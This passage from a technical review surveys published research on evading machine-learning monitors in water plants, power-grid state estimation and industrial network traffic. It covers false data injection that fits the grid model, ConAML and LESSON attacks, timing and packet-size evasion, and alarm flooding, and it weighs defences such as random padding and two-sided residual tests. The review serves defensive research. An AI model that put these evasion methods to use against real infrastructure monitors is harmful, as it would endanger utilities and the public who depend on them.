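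| Detector | No concealment | All 43 signals falsified | Four signals falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Recurrent network | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Convolutional network | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The similar results in the middle column make sense because data that closely resemble normal operation should get past any monitor that has learned to recognize it. However, the attacker had the same recordings of normal operation as the defender, which made the resemblance easier to achieve. With four signals, each detector kept at least half of its original recall.

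Zizzo and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer. They retrained their monitor from scratch with the same design and data, then tested the old attacks on the new version. Of the attacks that had fooled the first version, 18 of 23 also fooled the second when it watched only sensors, and 15 of 27 did when it watched pumps and valves too. A utility that only retrained its monitor would therefore have caught about 22% of these attacks in the first case and 44% in the second.

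The attacks that began by feeding the monitor its own predictions transferred best. They left the error well below the alarm threshold. The other attacks stopped at 90% or 95% of the threshold, so a small difference between the two versions of the monitor could push the error over it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested four of the 102 possible pairings on shared data and measured the fraction of altered samples that the second detector misclassified.

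| Attack made for | Presented to | Gradient attack | Correlated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, SWaT | Random forest | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Nearest-neighbour detector, BATADAL | Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree, BATADAL | Nearest-neighbour detector | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree, SWaT | Convolutional network | 0.1214 | 0.1214 |

They read the last row as a failure to transfer. The decision tree works on groups of four readings and the convolutional network on single ones, so they conclude that detectors that handle time differently protect each other. But 0.1214 is again the share of attack samples, and a detector that labelled every sample normal would be wrong on exactly those samples. If it did, concealment succeeded completely for this pairing. The published rate doesn't separate attack samples from normal ones, so it can't show which happened and is a poor basis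 for choosing detectors with different time windows as a defence.

### Why the results disagree

Kravchik and Shabtai's results differ from most of the others largely because of who receives the false reading. As the previous section explained, an attacker who deceives only the monitor avoids the conflict between causing harm and looking normal. Zizzo and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare the two lines of work. Success against a monitor alone doesn't show whether evasion works when the attacker faces that conflict.

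Ghosh and colleagues place their attacker between the sensors and the controllers, and a 1% shift could leave most physical attacks intact. That might seem to remove the dilemma Kravchik and Shabtai described. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, citing Kravchik and Shabtai's design, and its recall fell from 0.991 to zero under attack.

The two networks appear to be quite different, however. Kravchik and Shabtai's model learned normal behaviour, predicted the next readings from a sequence of earlier ones and had a recall of 0.79. The benchmark's version takes a single reading of each signal and outputs a label, and its near-perfect recall suggests that it was trained on labelled attacks. Such a classifier can draw its boundary very close to both normal and attack data, so a slight shift across all the sensors may be enough to cross it. To fool a predictor, the attacker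 has to close the whole gap between the predicted and reported values. This could explain why 1% was enough to fool the benchmark's classifier, while changes of up to 0.05 in normalised units never fooled Kravchik and Shabtai's model.

Detectors that learn from normal data alone don't always withstand evasion better than classifiers. In the benchmark, the recurrent autoencoder did no better than the classifiers. The benchmark measured only the detectors' outputs and didn't test how the plant would respond if a controller received the shifted readings.

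Some of Kravchik and Shabtai's searches may also have failed because the search is difficult. As the previous section described, a step meant to improve an attack on a predictor can make it worse. Zizzo and colleagues dealt with this by using an optimiser that tries different step sizes before every move. Kravchik and Shabtai also adapted their step size, but a stronger search might have found readings that theirs missed.

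Results are also hard to compare because Erba and colleagues measure recall, the share of attack time that the monitor flags, while Zizzo and colleagues count an attack as hidden only if the monitor misses all of it. Suppose ten attacks last 100 minutes each and concealment leaves a recall of 0.12. The monitor might flag 12 minutes of every attack, in which case operators would get a warning each time and no attack would count as hidden. Or it might flag all of one attack and 20 minutes of another, leaving eight hidden. The drop in recall from 0.68 to 0.12 that Erba and colleagues report could therefore mean very different things for operators.

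Kravchik and Shabtai called for tests on a real system, which are still needed to answer their question. Such a test would send the same false readings to a controller and a monitor while the process runs, and record both the physical effect and the alarms. The live WADI trials and Erba and colleagues' later emulation of a water network altered only what the monitor received.

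## How does evasion work against power-grid monitors?

A control centre can't measure every voltage and flow in a power grid, and its readings are noisy. It therefore runs state estimation, which calculates the grid's voltages and flows from the available measurements. Operators use the result to schedule generators, set prices and check whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. In a false data injection attack, the attacker falsifies measurements to make the estimate wrong. State estimation includes a check for bad measurements, so the attacker usually has to get past that check as well as any machine learning monitor.

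### Two meters, one quantity

The simplest form of state estimation uses the linear model

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ lists the $m$ measurements and $x$ the $n$ unknown state variables, usually the voltage phase angles at the grid's buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet). The matrix $H$ depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, and $e$ is measurement error. The estimator finds the state $\hat{x}$ for which $H\hat{x}$ best fits the measurements, giving more weight to more accurate meters. The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the part of the measurements that this estimate doesn't fit. If the length of $r$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system treats the measurements as bad data.

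Suppose two equally accurate meters read the same quantity, whose true value is 10. The best estimate is their average.

| Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
| 12 (false) | 10 | 11 | 1 and −1 |
| 12 (false) | 12 (false) | 12 | 0 and 0 |

If an attacker falsifies one meter, the estimate moves to 11 and both readings differ from it. The residual has a length of about 1.4, so a threshold of 1 would catch the attack. If the attacker falsifies both meters, the estimate is wrong by 2 but the residual is zero, so no threshold can catch the attack.

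### Errors that fit the grid model

Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the measurements. The new estimate is $\hat{x}+c$, and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

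which is the same as before. An error that is consistent with the grid model is therefore invisible to the residual test. In the two-meter example, adding 2 to both readings is such an error, but adding 2 to only one is not.

The attacker needs to know $H$ and control enough meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that any set of more than $m-n$ meters is enough. For example, a standard test grid with 118 buses has 186 meters on its lines and 117 unknown angles, measured against a reference bus. An attacker who controls 70 of the meters leaves only 116 true readings, too few to determine 117 unknowns, so there is always some false state that fits every true reading. A smaller set can also work if the attacker chooses the meters well.

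To rule out these attacks, a defender would have to protect enough meters to determine the grid's state from those meters alone. Any change to the state would then show up in at least one protected meter. On this grid that takes at least 117 meters, nearly two thirds of the total.

### Why researchers added learned detectors

Protecting that many meters is expensive, and so is installing phasor measurement units, which take GPS-synchronised measurements. By contrast, a learned detector is only software in the control centre. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020) also describes weaknesses in several statistical alternatives. Some miss a small error in one part of the grid, and others miss replayed readings because they have the same distribution as normal ones.

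A learned detector can catch an error that fits the grid's equations if the resulting state is unusual. In the two-meter example, the two readings of 12 agree, but a detector trained on past readings could flag them if the quantity has always been between 9.5 and 10.5 at that time of day.

The attacker must now pass both checks, which makes evasion harder than with an image classifier. Any extra change $v$ meant to fool the detector $f$ must also fit the grid model, so the attacker needs

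$$f(z+a+v)=\text{"normal"} \quad \text{and} \quad v = Hd \ \text{ for some } d.$$

With only two meters measuring one quantity, the attacker would have to lower both readings together to avoid detection, which undoes the attack. In a larger grid, the attacker can falsify other meters as well. Suppose a second pair measures a neighbouring quantity whose true value is also 10, and the detector raises an alarm when the two estimates differ by more than 1. The attacker can falsify four meters instead of two, keeping the first pair at 12 and setting the second pair to 11.5. The meters in each pair then agree and the estimates differ by only 0.5, so there is no alarm, even though the first estimate is still wrong by 2.

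### How well did *ConAML* pass both checks?

Li and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated 39-bus grid with 46 line-flow meters. Their neural detector was 98.3% accurate on ordinary data, half of which contained false data injections. The *ConAML* attack starts with false data that already passes the residual test. It then changes that data in small steps that follow the detector's gradient, adjusting each step to fit the grid model. An attacker who controls ten meters has at least two free choices within the grid model's constraints.

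The table shows how much of the altered false data the detector still caught.

| What the attacker knows | 10 meters | 13 meters | 15 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and all readings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector, but only the compromised meters' readings | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| All readings, but not the detector | 21.1% | 48.9% | 30.0% |
| Only the compromised meters' readings | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% |

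The last row shows the black-box attack, in which the attacker trained a surrogate detector on similar data. It did better than the attack in the row above, even though the attacker in that row could see more readings. An attacker who can't see the other meters looks for one change that works for many possible readings from those meters. Such a change probably depends less on details specific to the surrogate, so it transfers better to the target detector.

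"Black-box" here refers only to the detector. All four attackers know the linear relations among the meters they control, which in this experiment came from the exact $H$. Someone who knows $H$ can also calculate examples of false data without attacking a real grid, which weakens the earlier feasibility review's objection that an attacker would need recordings of anomalies to train a surrogate.

Li and colleagues also tried the autoencoder method that Erba and colleagues had used on water data. The neural detector caught none of the resulting readings, but more than 90% of them violated the grid's equations, so the residual test would have removed those. Dropping either check would therefore make the attacker's job easier.

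### Detectors that also locate the attack

Some neural detectors label each meter "normal" or "attacked" so that operators know which readings to distrust. In *LESSON*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2024) attacked such detectors on simulated grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. Before the attack, the detectors labelled more than 99% of individual meters correctly. They labelled every meter correctly in 93–98% of samples, and the researchers attacked only those samples.

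*LESSON* searches for changes to the state variables and then calculates the readings that would follow from them. These readings always fit the grid model, so the residual test can't detect them. *LESSON* also varies how much the attacker has to achieve. In the easiest version, only the meters that carried the original false data have to look normal, and the intended error in the estimate can change. In the hardest, every meter has to look normal and the intended error has to stay the same.

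They report how often the attack succeeded, not how often the detector caught it. For small injections on the 118-bus grid, all four versions succeeded every time. The success rates for large injections on that grid were lower:

| Meters that must look normal | Intended error may change | Intended error stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Those carrying the original false data | 80.5% | 75.3% |
| All | 55.2% | 42.2% |

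In the hardest version, the detector still flagged at least one meter in about 58% of cases. Large injections, which would mislead operators most, were also harder to hide on the smaller grids. When every meter on the 14-bus grid had to look normal but the error could change, the success rate fell from 98.7% for small injections to 24.4% for large ones.

The attacker in these tests knew everything about the grid and the detector and could falsify many meters. Tian and colleagues call this an upper limit on the threat. When they put half of the remaining meters out of the attacker's reach, the attack succeeded less often. They did this by setting the changes to those meters to zero at each step. This can make the falsified readings inconsistent with the grid model, so some of the attacks counted as successes might fail the residual test.

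The attack could also shift any phase angle by up to one radian (about 57 degrees), which is a very generous limit because the linear model assumes that angles at neighbouring buses are almost equal. The actual shifts may have been much smaller, and halving the limit made little difference. Tian and colleagues expect success to fall to almost zero in many cases if the limit is 0.01 radians.

### Random padding as a defence

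The *ConAML* team then looked for a defence in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021). They trained a detector for the 118-bus grid that caught 98.6% of ordinary false data. White-box evasion reduced the detection rate to between 0.9% and 18.9%, depending on which meters the attacker controlled and how large each step was.

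Training the detector on altered examples raised those rates to between 5.9% and 69.3%, but training took about 650 seconds instead of ten. Another defence, distillation, trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities to make it less sensitive to small changes. The distilled networks caught at most 58% of the altered data. The researchers also trained a separate network to tell altered false data from ordinary false data, but it never did so reliably. Both kinds satisfy the same grid equations and looked very similar when plotted.

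Their own defence adds zeros before or after the list of readings, in a position chosen at random each time. The network learns to work with any position, but the attacker doesn't know which one it will use next. If an attack works for only one position, and the padded list has length $P$, the detector should catch a share of

$$1-\frac{1}{P-m+1}$$

of the attacks. One added zero allows two positions and should stop half of them, while ten zeros should stop about 91%. In the simulation, detection rose sharply with the first one or two zeros and more slowly after that. It didn't follow the formula exactly, because some attacks worked for more than one position.

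Padding also lowered accuracy from 98.9% to about 96%, and recall without evasion from 98.6% to about 95%. The researchers consider this a slight loss, but because half of their samples were normal, these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from roughly 0.8% to 3%. At one estimate a minute, that would be about 43 false alarms a day instead of 12.

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, extended the idea by training on several padded copies of each sample. They report that compromising around 4% of the meters can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. The smallest share they list is 18 of 411 meters on a 300-bus grid, and the share on the 14-bus grid is three of 20. They show training curves for the padded detectors but don't state how many attacks those detectors caught, so the paper is weak evidence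 for the defence.

In a later version of the method, *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) replaced the zeros with random values that resemble the less important readings. The paper reports detection rates from tests on four grids with 14 to 300 buses.

| Detector | Altered false data caught |
|---|---|
| No defence | 30–40% |
| Trained on altered examples | 59–64% |
| Padded with zeros | 93–95% |
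| Padded with random realistic values | 92–96% |

The random values were meant to be harder for an attacker to predict than zeros, but they made no clear difference in these tests. They did better than zeros on two grids and worse on the other two, by about one percentage point at most. With 1,000 test samples, chance alone could explain differences that small.

The paper also argues that padding adds columns to $H$, so false data that passed the old residual test would generally fail the new one. This argument doesn't work as written, because extra columns give the estimator more ways to fit the readings, and any error that fitted the old model still fits the new one. The case for padding therefore rests on the measured detection rates.

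Those detection rates depend on what the attacker knows. The attacker in the 2026 tests had the network and its training data but did not know about the padding, and the researchers left attacks designed against it for future work. Li and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that an attacker could look for changes that work across many padding positions, though they expected this to take more effort and to limit how much false data the attacker could inject. *ConAML* had used a similar approach to cope with unknown meter readings, so an attacker who knows about the padding may well succeed. Until someone tests such an attack, the detection rate above 90% applies only to attackers who don't expect padding.

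### Data that fit too well

Some newer attacks don't need $H$. Instead, a neural network trained on past measurements generates a complete set of plausible readings, which the attacker sends in place of the real ones. Liu, Wu and Liu found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) that such readings can be detected because they are too consistent.

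Real meters disagree slightly. Two meters measuring a true value of 10 might report 10.1 and 9.8. A network trained to minimise squared error produces the average of what it has seen in similar conditions, so it might report 10.0 for both. In general, the best possible generator of this kind outputs

$$G(c) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid c],$$

the expected measurements given its input $c$. Random meter noise that the input can't predict averages out. This is hard to notice in the raw readings, because changes in demand are much larger than the noise. State estimation accounts for those changes, and the missing noise then shows up as an unusually small residual.

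Liu and colleagues measured the total residual as

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the usual error of meter $i$. If the noise follows a normal distribution, $J$ should average about $m-n$. Their 14-bus grid had 68 measurements and 27 unknowns, so the expected value was 41, and the usual test raised an alarm above 56.9. Median values for three kinds of generated attack were between 1.9 and 10. The standard test passed them because it reacts only to large values.

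The proposed fix raises an alarm when $J$ is too high or too low. On the 14-bus grid, the normal range for $J$ was 25.0 to 59.7.

| Grid | Attacks caught by the usual test | Attacks caught by the two-sided test | False positive rate of the two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 1–5% | 89–93% | 4.0% |
| 118-bus | 2–5% | 99% | 4.1% |

The two-sided test needs no examples of attacks and almost no extra computing time. On the 14-bus grid, attackers couldn't avoid it by stopping their network's training early, before the noise disappears. Whenever an attack passed the usual test about as often as normal data, the two-sided test caught at least 73% of the samples.

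Learned detectors did not necessarily do better. One neural detector, trained on the older kind of false data, scored at least 0.99 on that data but zero on every generated attack. Three standard anomaly detectors that examined the full list of residuals caught at most 6% of the generated attacks, because they look for points far from the normal data and these attacks lie unusually close to its centre. The reconstruction-based detectors in water systems might have the same problem. It could be worth testing whether they work better if they also flag unusually low errors, especially against attacks that use an autoencoder for concealment.

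The results depend on the kind of noise. In a separate test on the 14-bus grid, the two-sided test caught almost all instances of one generated attack when the noise was normally distributed, but only 70–88% when the noise had a different distribution or was correlated between meters. A classifier trained on 100 labelled examples of attacks and 100 of normal data still caught about 99%, but its false positive rate was 6–10%. At one estimate a minute, even the two-sided test's 4% false positive rate would produce about 58 false alarms a day.

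An attacker who knows about the test could add artificial noise to the generated readings, but would need a good estimate of each meter's normal noise. Liu and colleagues leave such attackers for future work. The test also can't detect the original attack of Liu, Ning and Reiter or the attacks in *ConAML* and *LESSON*. These attacks add an error to real measurements without changing the residual, so the genuine noise remains.

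### What the test grids leave out

*ConAML*, *LESSON* and the padding studies all use the linear "DC" model. According to Sayghe and colleagues, this model ignores line resistance and assumes that every bus has the same voltage magnitude. It also leaves out reactive power, the power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Control centres accept these simplifications because the full "AC" model takes longer to solve.

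In the AC model, $z = h(x) + e$, where $h$ is not linear. To leave the residual unchanged, the attacker has to add

$$a = h(\hat{x}+c)-h(\hat{x}),$$

which depends on the grid's current state as well as on its equations. An error calculated from the DC model would leave some mismatch, and the mismatch would tend to grow with the size of the injection. The DC results for large injections may therefore overstate what would work against an AC estimator. But the AC model doesn't rule out evasion, because the generated attacks that Liu and colleagues studied passed its usual residual test 95–99% of the time.

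All these experiments used simulated transmission grids, which have more measurements than unknowns. Local distribution grids have fewer meters, some of which report at most once every 15 minutes, and operators fill the gaps with forecasts or past data. The residual test therefore has fewer redundant measurements to compare. If a grid had only as many independent measurements as unknowns, the estimator could fit any readings perfectly and the residual would always be zero.

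The simulations also keep the grid's layout fixed. Real grid operators switch lines in and out, which changes $H$. An attacker with an old copy of $H$ would then calculate errors that don't fit the new layout, but a detector trained on the old layout might also raise false alarms or miss attacks. The noise-deficiency study leaves changing layouts for future work.

The experiments also do not show the consequences of a false estimate. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a generated attack changed the estimated values by more than it changed the readings, with a median ratio of 1.38. They did not test whether an attacker could steer the estimate towards a chosen value, or whether an operator would act on a false estimate and cause an overload or a blackout.

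## Can monitors of industrial network traffic be evaded?

A network traffic monitor works from a summary of the messages that devices send each other, so an attacker has to change the messages to influence the summary. In published experiments, such changes cut the recall of some industrial traffic monitors from above 0.9 to almost zero. Many other studies edited the summary directly, which a real attacker usually can't do.

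### From packets to features

Most traffic monitors evaluate numerical summaries of network traffic rather than raw messages. Software copies the packets passing through a network switch, groups those exchanged by two devices into a "flow", and calculates a set of numbers, called features, for each flow. The features include counts of packets and bytes, packet sizes and the intervals between packets. Some monitors add protocol fields, such as the type of command. *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations* (Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that calculates more than 80 features per flow.

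Suppose a device sends four messages of 60, 60, 60 and 100 bytes, one second apart. The flow has four packets, 280 bytes, a mean size of 70 bytes, a duration of three seconds and a mean gap of one second. Several of these numbers determine each other. For example,

$$\text{duration} = (\text{packets} - 1) \times \text{mean gap}.$$

Someone editing the table could lower the mean size to 65 bytes without changing anything else, but four real messages totalling 280 bytes always have a mean of 70. To get a mean of 65, the device would have to send 20 fewer bytes, which also changes the total and may change the largest size. These side effects can raise or lower the monitor's score. The messages must also remain valid, and an attacker's command must still have its intended effect.

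The attacker also controls only one side of the connection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) assumes that attackers decide what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim answers, so they can change 42 features of a general network dataset. The study caps each change at a value between 0.05 and 0.5 on a rescaled logarithmic axis. The lowest cap lets a typical feature grow by about 18% and the highest by a factor of about five, so a change that looks small on this axis can be large in the actual traffic.

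### Edited features and working traffic

Researchers test these monitors with feature-space and problem-space attacks. According to *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a feature-space attack edits the model's input features directly, while a problem-space attack produces valid traffic that someone could replay on a network.

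Researchers disagree about how much feature-space results show about real evasion. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat their own edits as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that matching traffic exists. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) likewise warns that unconstrained edits can produce records that no real flow could generate. However, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) defends constrained edits as an established approximation of realistic evasion. Its attack moves the changeable features of each malicious flow towards the average normal flow. Moving them all the way would give every malicious flow the same values for those features, so the study uses results only up to 70% of the way. Its constraints rule out only the most obviously impossible changes.

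*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* checked whether the packet counts, durations and intervals in traffic records agreed with each other. Roughly 44–67% of records that had been edited directly failed the check. Some records calculated from packets whose timing had been changed also failed, occasionally about as often, so the check may reject some traffic that could actually occur.

Editing a model's input features directly is a quick way to find out whether it is fragile, but the success rate of these edits does not measure how often an attacker would succeed. It may overestimate that rate because some edited records could not occur in real traffic, or underestimate it because real messages can change by more than the test allows. Tests that generate working traffic give stronger evidence because the monitor would calculate its features from actual messages. The strongest test would send those messages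 to real equipment and check that they still have the intended effect.

### Two studies that edited records

*Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first automated evasion tests on industrial intrusion detectors that learn from labelled attacks. The data came from a small power-system testbed with two generators and four protective relays. Of the 128 features in the data, 116 were electrical measurements, and the rest came from control-panel logs, relay logs and intrusion alerts. The study is therefore mainly about process data, although later papers often cite it when discussing network monitors.

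Anthi and colleagues assumed that the attacker was an insider, such as a chief network engineer, who had the data and knew the features but not the detector's exact configuration. They altered attack records to fool a neural network and then tested two other models on them. The F1 score fell by 6 percentage points for a random forest and by 11 for a single decision tree. A preprint with the same title (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) had reported losses of 16 and 20 points on a test set with a much larger share of attacks, so papers that quote different versions give different figures.

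The detectors were weak even before the attacks were altered. Their F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.87 in cross-validation on the training data, but only 0.61 and 0.60 on the separate test data. The published counts show that they flagged about 55% of attack records and about 40% of normal ones. After the most damaging alterations, recall fell to 34% for the random forest and 27% for the decision tree. Some other alterations made the attacks easier to detect.

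Anthi and colleagues then tried adversarial training, adding 10% of the records from the most damaging altered set to the training data. The random forest improved against every other set, with an F1 score of up to 0.76. The decision tree reached 0.80 but improved substantially against only about 30% of the sets. These scores are higher than the detectors' original scores on unaltered data, which suggests that more than resistance to evasion improved. The added records were altered versions of test records, so the new training data included versions of some of the attacks used in testing.

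Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used the same method to alter sensor and actuator data from SWaT, the water treatment testbed. They added 112,480 of the altered samples to normal data, trained three kinds of detector on the mixture, and tested the detectors on the original attack recording. They did not measure how often the altered samples evaded a detector.

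The paper reports accuracy of up to 95%, but 88% of the recording is normal operation. Its random forest was 88% accurate even though it labelled all 53,900 attack samples as normal. The paper gives the model's recall as 1.0 because it counts normal operation, rather than attacks, as the class to detect. The best detector caught about 63% of the attack samples with no false alarms. This is a useful result for training without original attack records, but the altered samples came from the same recording as the test data, so it doesn't show that the detector would catch new attacks.

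### Messages with different timing and size

Galli and colleagues edited recorded packets instead of features. They used a simulated electrical substation whose devices communicate through Modbus TCP, a common industrial protocol. Its control computers request the same readings on a fixed schedule, so normal traffic is very regular. The attacker controlled one device and could delay its malicious messages, make them larger, or both. The researchers then recalculated the features from the altered packets.

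They trained three tree-based classifiers for each of three attacker positions. For each change, the table gives the range of recall across the classifiers and variants.

| Device the attacker controls | No change | Delayed | Enlarged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the industrial network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0–0.52 | 0–0.25 |
| Operator's control computer | 0.78–0.84 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.36–0.79 | 0.20–0.82 |
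| Field device | 0.91–0.95 | 0–0.26 | 0–0.41 | 0.27–0.62 |

Recall fell below 0.5 in 31 of the 45 combinations. Delays had almost no effect when the attacker was outside the network. Galli and colleagues attribute this to the already irregular timing of traffic from outside. The classifiers probably relied more on timing inside the network, where traffic is regular.

The attacker didn't know the features or the model and couldn't see its classifications. Such simple changes probably worked because the classifiers had learned the usual size and timing of the recorded attacks rather than what made the commands harmful. Testing on unaltered traffic, where recall was 1.00, did not reveal this weakness.

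Making both changes sometimes evaded detection less well than making one. For the random forest and the operator's computer, recall was 0.22 after the longer delays but 0.82 after both delays and enlargement, close to its value without any change. Decision trees divide the features into many separate regions, and the second change may have moved the flows back into a region labelled "attack". This explanation is likelier than Galli and colleagues' suggestion that the combined changes resemble ordinary variation in traffic, because such a resemblance should make an attack harder to detect.

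This is better evidence than edited features, but the researchers altered packets only in files. They checked the format and discarded malformed messages, but never sent any to a device. A real controller might reject an enlarged message or answer it differently. The length of each delay also depended on when the next message appeared in the recording. A live attacker would have to predict when that message would arrive, which is easier if messages follow a regular schedule.

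### False alarms from harmless messages

*Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) tested alarm flooding under conditions closer to those of a working network. A device assumed to be compromised by the attacker sent altered but harmless sensor messages to a real server in a laboratory, and the server accepted them. The researchers recorded this traffic and ran four published detectors on it.

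All four models had correctly labelled every ordinary message of this type. After the messages were altered, one model flagged 80% of them as attacks and the other three flagged all of them. The attacker did not know the models or the features they used. It is easier to show that false alarms like these are feasible than to show that an attack can be concealed, because the altered messages don't have to carry a working attack.

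Ahsan and Liu also simulated a security team that could investigate 120 alerts an hour, and found that false alarms could delay genuine investigations by up to two hours over a day. This may understate the threat, because the simulation kept total alerts below what the team could handle. In their scenario, 50,000 devices each send one message a second. If an attacker controlled 1% of the devices and a detector flagged 80% of their messages, the detector would raise 400 false alarms a second. The team could keep up only if its software grouped repeated alarms.

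Retraining on some of the altered messages stopped these false alarms but changed how well the detectors caught real attacks. In the detector that Ahsan and Liu examined most closely, recall for attacks on databases fell from 92% to 19%, and recall for port scans, which probe a computer for open services, fell from 51% to zero. Recall for password attacks rose from 14% to 89%. Overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes.

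### Why time windows matter

Many traffic monitors divide time into windows and calculate features for each one. Suppose a monitor uses two-second windows and raises an alarm when a window contains more than seven messages. The same one-second burst of ten messages triggers the alarm if it falls inside one window, but not if it straddles two windows with five messages in each.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, published in October 2026, tested whether an attacker could exploit this sensitivity by changing only the timing of their own traffic. The study covered 14 attack categories in two industrial datasets and used three kinds of classifier. It measured success as the share of previously detected attack windows that no longer led to a detection.

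Success rates varied widely. In five of the seven categories in the first dataset, they were at most 1.4%. For ransomware, the rate reached 41% against a neural network but about 6% against the two tree-based models. In the second dataset, success rates were 85–96% for one category of denial-of-service attack, which overloads a service so that others can't use it.

The effect was confined to flows with enough packets to spread over several windows, but a large number of packets was not sufficient. The denial-of-service attacks with the highest success rates sent traffic slowly and held connections open, so success depended on how many windows a flow covered and where its packets fell. The study also counted a window as evaded if no packets remained in it, because the monitor then had no record to classify. Part of the measured success therefore came from missing records rather than misclassification.

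A monitor therefore shouldn't depend on one fixed division of time. Designers could calculate features over overlapping windows of several lengths or over the whole flow, although the study tested neither remedy. They could also have the monitor flag unexpected gaps in the records for investigation. Retraining the classifier may not be enough, because the problem arises when the software calculates the features.

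Separate timing checks helped against larger timing changes. In the attack category with the most complete tests, four checks together missed about 84% of the altered traffic when the changes were smallest and 34% when they were largest. However, smaller changes also did less to hide the attack.

### What the attacker can see and change

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes | Evidence |
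|---|---|---|---|
| Anthi and colleagues | The data and features, but not the exact model | Features of attack records | Edited records, mostly electrical measurements |
| Mustafa and colleagues | The plant and the neural network used to make the samples | Sensor and actuator values | Edited records used for training, with no evasion rate |
| Galli and colleagues | That a trained monitor is in use | Timing and size of one device's messages | Altered recordings with format checks |
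| Ahsan and Liu | That the monitor uses recorded packets | Harmless messages from one device | Messages that a real server accepted |
| *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* | The timing of their own traffic and roughly how the windows work | Timing of their own messages | Altered recordings |

The attackers in the three 2026 studies know much less than Anthi and colleagues' insider, but they already control a device that sends traffic. None of them needs to see how the monitor classifies traffic, so hiding its classifications would not have stopped any of the three. Doing so would hinder trial-and-error attacks, like the one Ghosh and colleagues used on water-system detectors.

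## What happens to forecasts, fault diagnosis and inspection images?

An attack can make a wind forecasting model predict the wrong output, or make a fault classifier name the wrong fault or report one in a healthy machine. In one study, small input changes raised the error of a national wind forecasting model almost ninefold but barely affected models for single wind farms. The harm depends on what people or software do with the wrong result. Only one of the studies below tampered with working equipment, a ventilator in a Greek factory. The others used recorded or simulated data.

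### Half a metre per second of wind

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) attacked two kinds of model that forecast hourly wind power output for the next eight hours. One is a convolutional network that predicts output for all of Germany from maps of forecast wind speeds. The other is a recurrent network that predicts one farm's output from its recent generation and a short series of forecast wind speeds. The attacker had white-box knowledge and could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. The table gives the typical error as a share of installed capacity.

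| Forecaster | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.2% | 5.2% | 46.2% |
| Germany, trained on altered inputs | 6.2% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Single farm | 12.9% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Single farm, trained on altered inputs | 13.2% | 13.3% | 15.0% |

With Germany's 2021 wind capacity of 63.9 gigawatts, the national forecast error would rise from about 3.3 to 29.5 gigawatts. Heinrich and colleagues calculated from a common turbine's power curve that a real change in wind speed of 0.5 metres per second should never alter output by more than 10% of rated power. Most of the error therefore came from the model's excessive sensitivity to small changes in wind speed.

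The national model uses five maps of 8,500 points for each hour it predicts, or 42,500 wind speeds, while the farm model uses one forecast speed per hour. Many small shifts can add up, as in the earlier 50-feature example. That probably explains much of the difference, although the two models also differ in design and training data.

The attacker could also choose the shape of the false forecast. This is more dangerous than causing a large random error because a plausible forecast attracts less attention. Heinrich and colleagues tried to make the forecast rise, fall, stay flat or zigzag. On their robustness scale, where 0 is very vulnerable and 1 is very robust, the national model scored at most 0.01 for each shape and the farm model at least 0.86. In one example, the farm forecast closely followed the attacker's target only when the attacker could change the input wind speeds by about 10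 metres per second.

An attacker would need control of the whole weather feed to attack the national model in this way, because the attack makes coordinated changes across the maps. A grid operator who received the same forecast through a second channel could compare the two copies.

### When do reserves absorb a wrong forecast?

A grid operator has to keep generation equal to demand from moment to moment. The operator uses forecasts to decide how much generation to schedule, and covers forecast errors with reserves, such as generators or batteries that can respond quickly.

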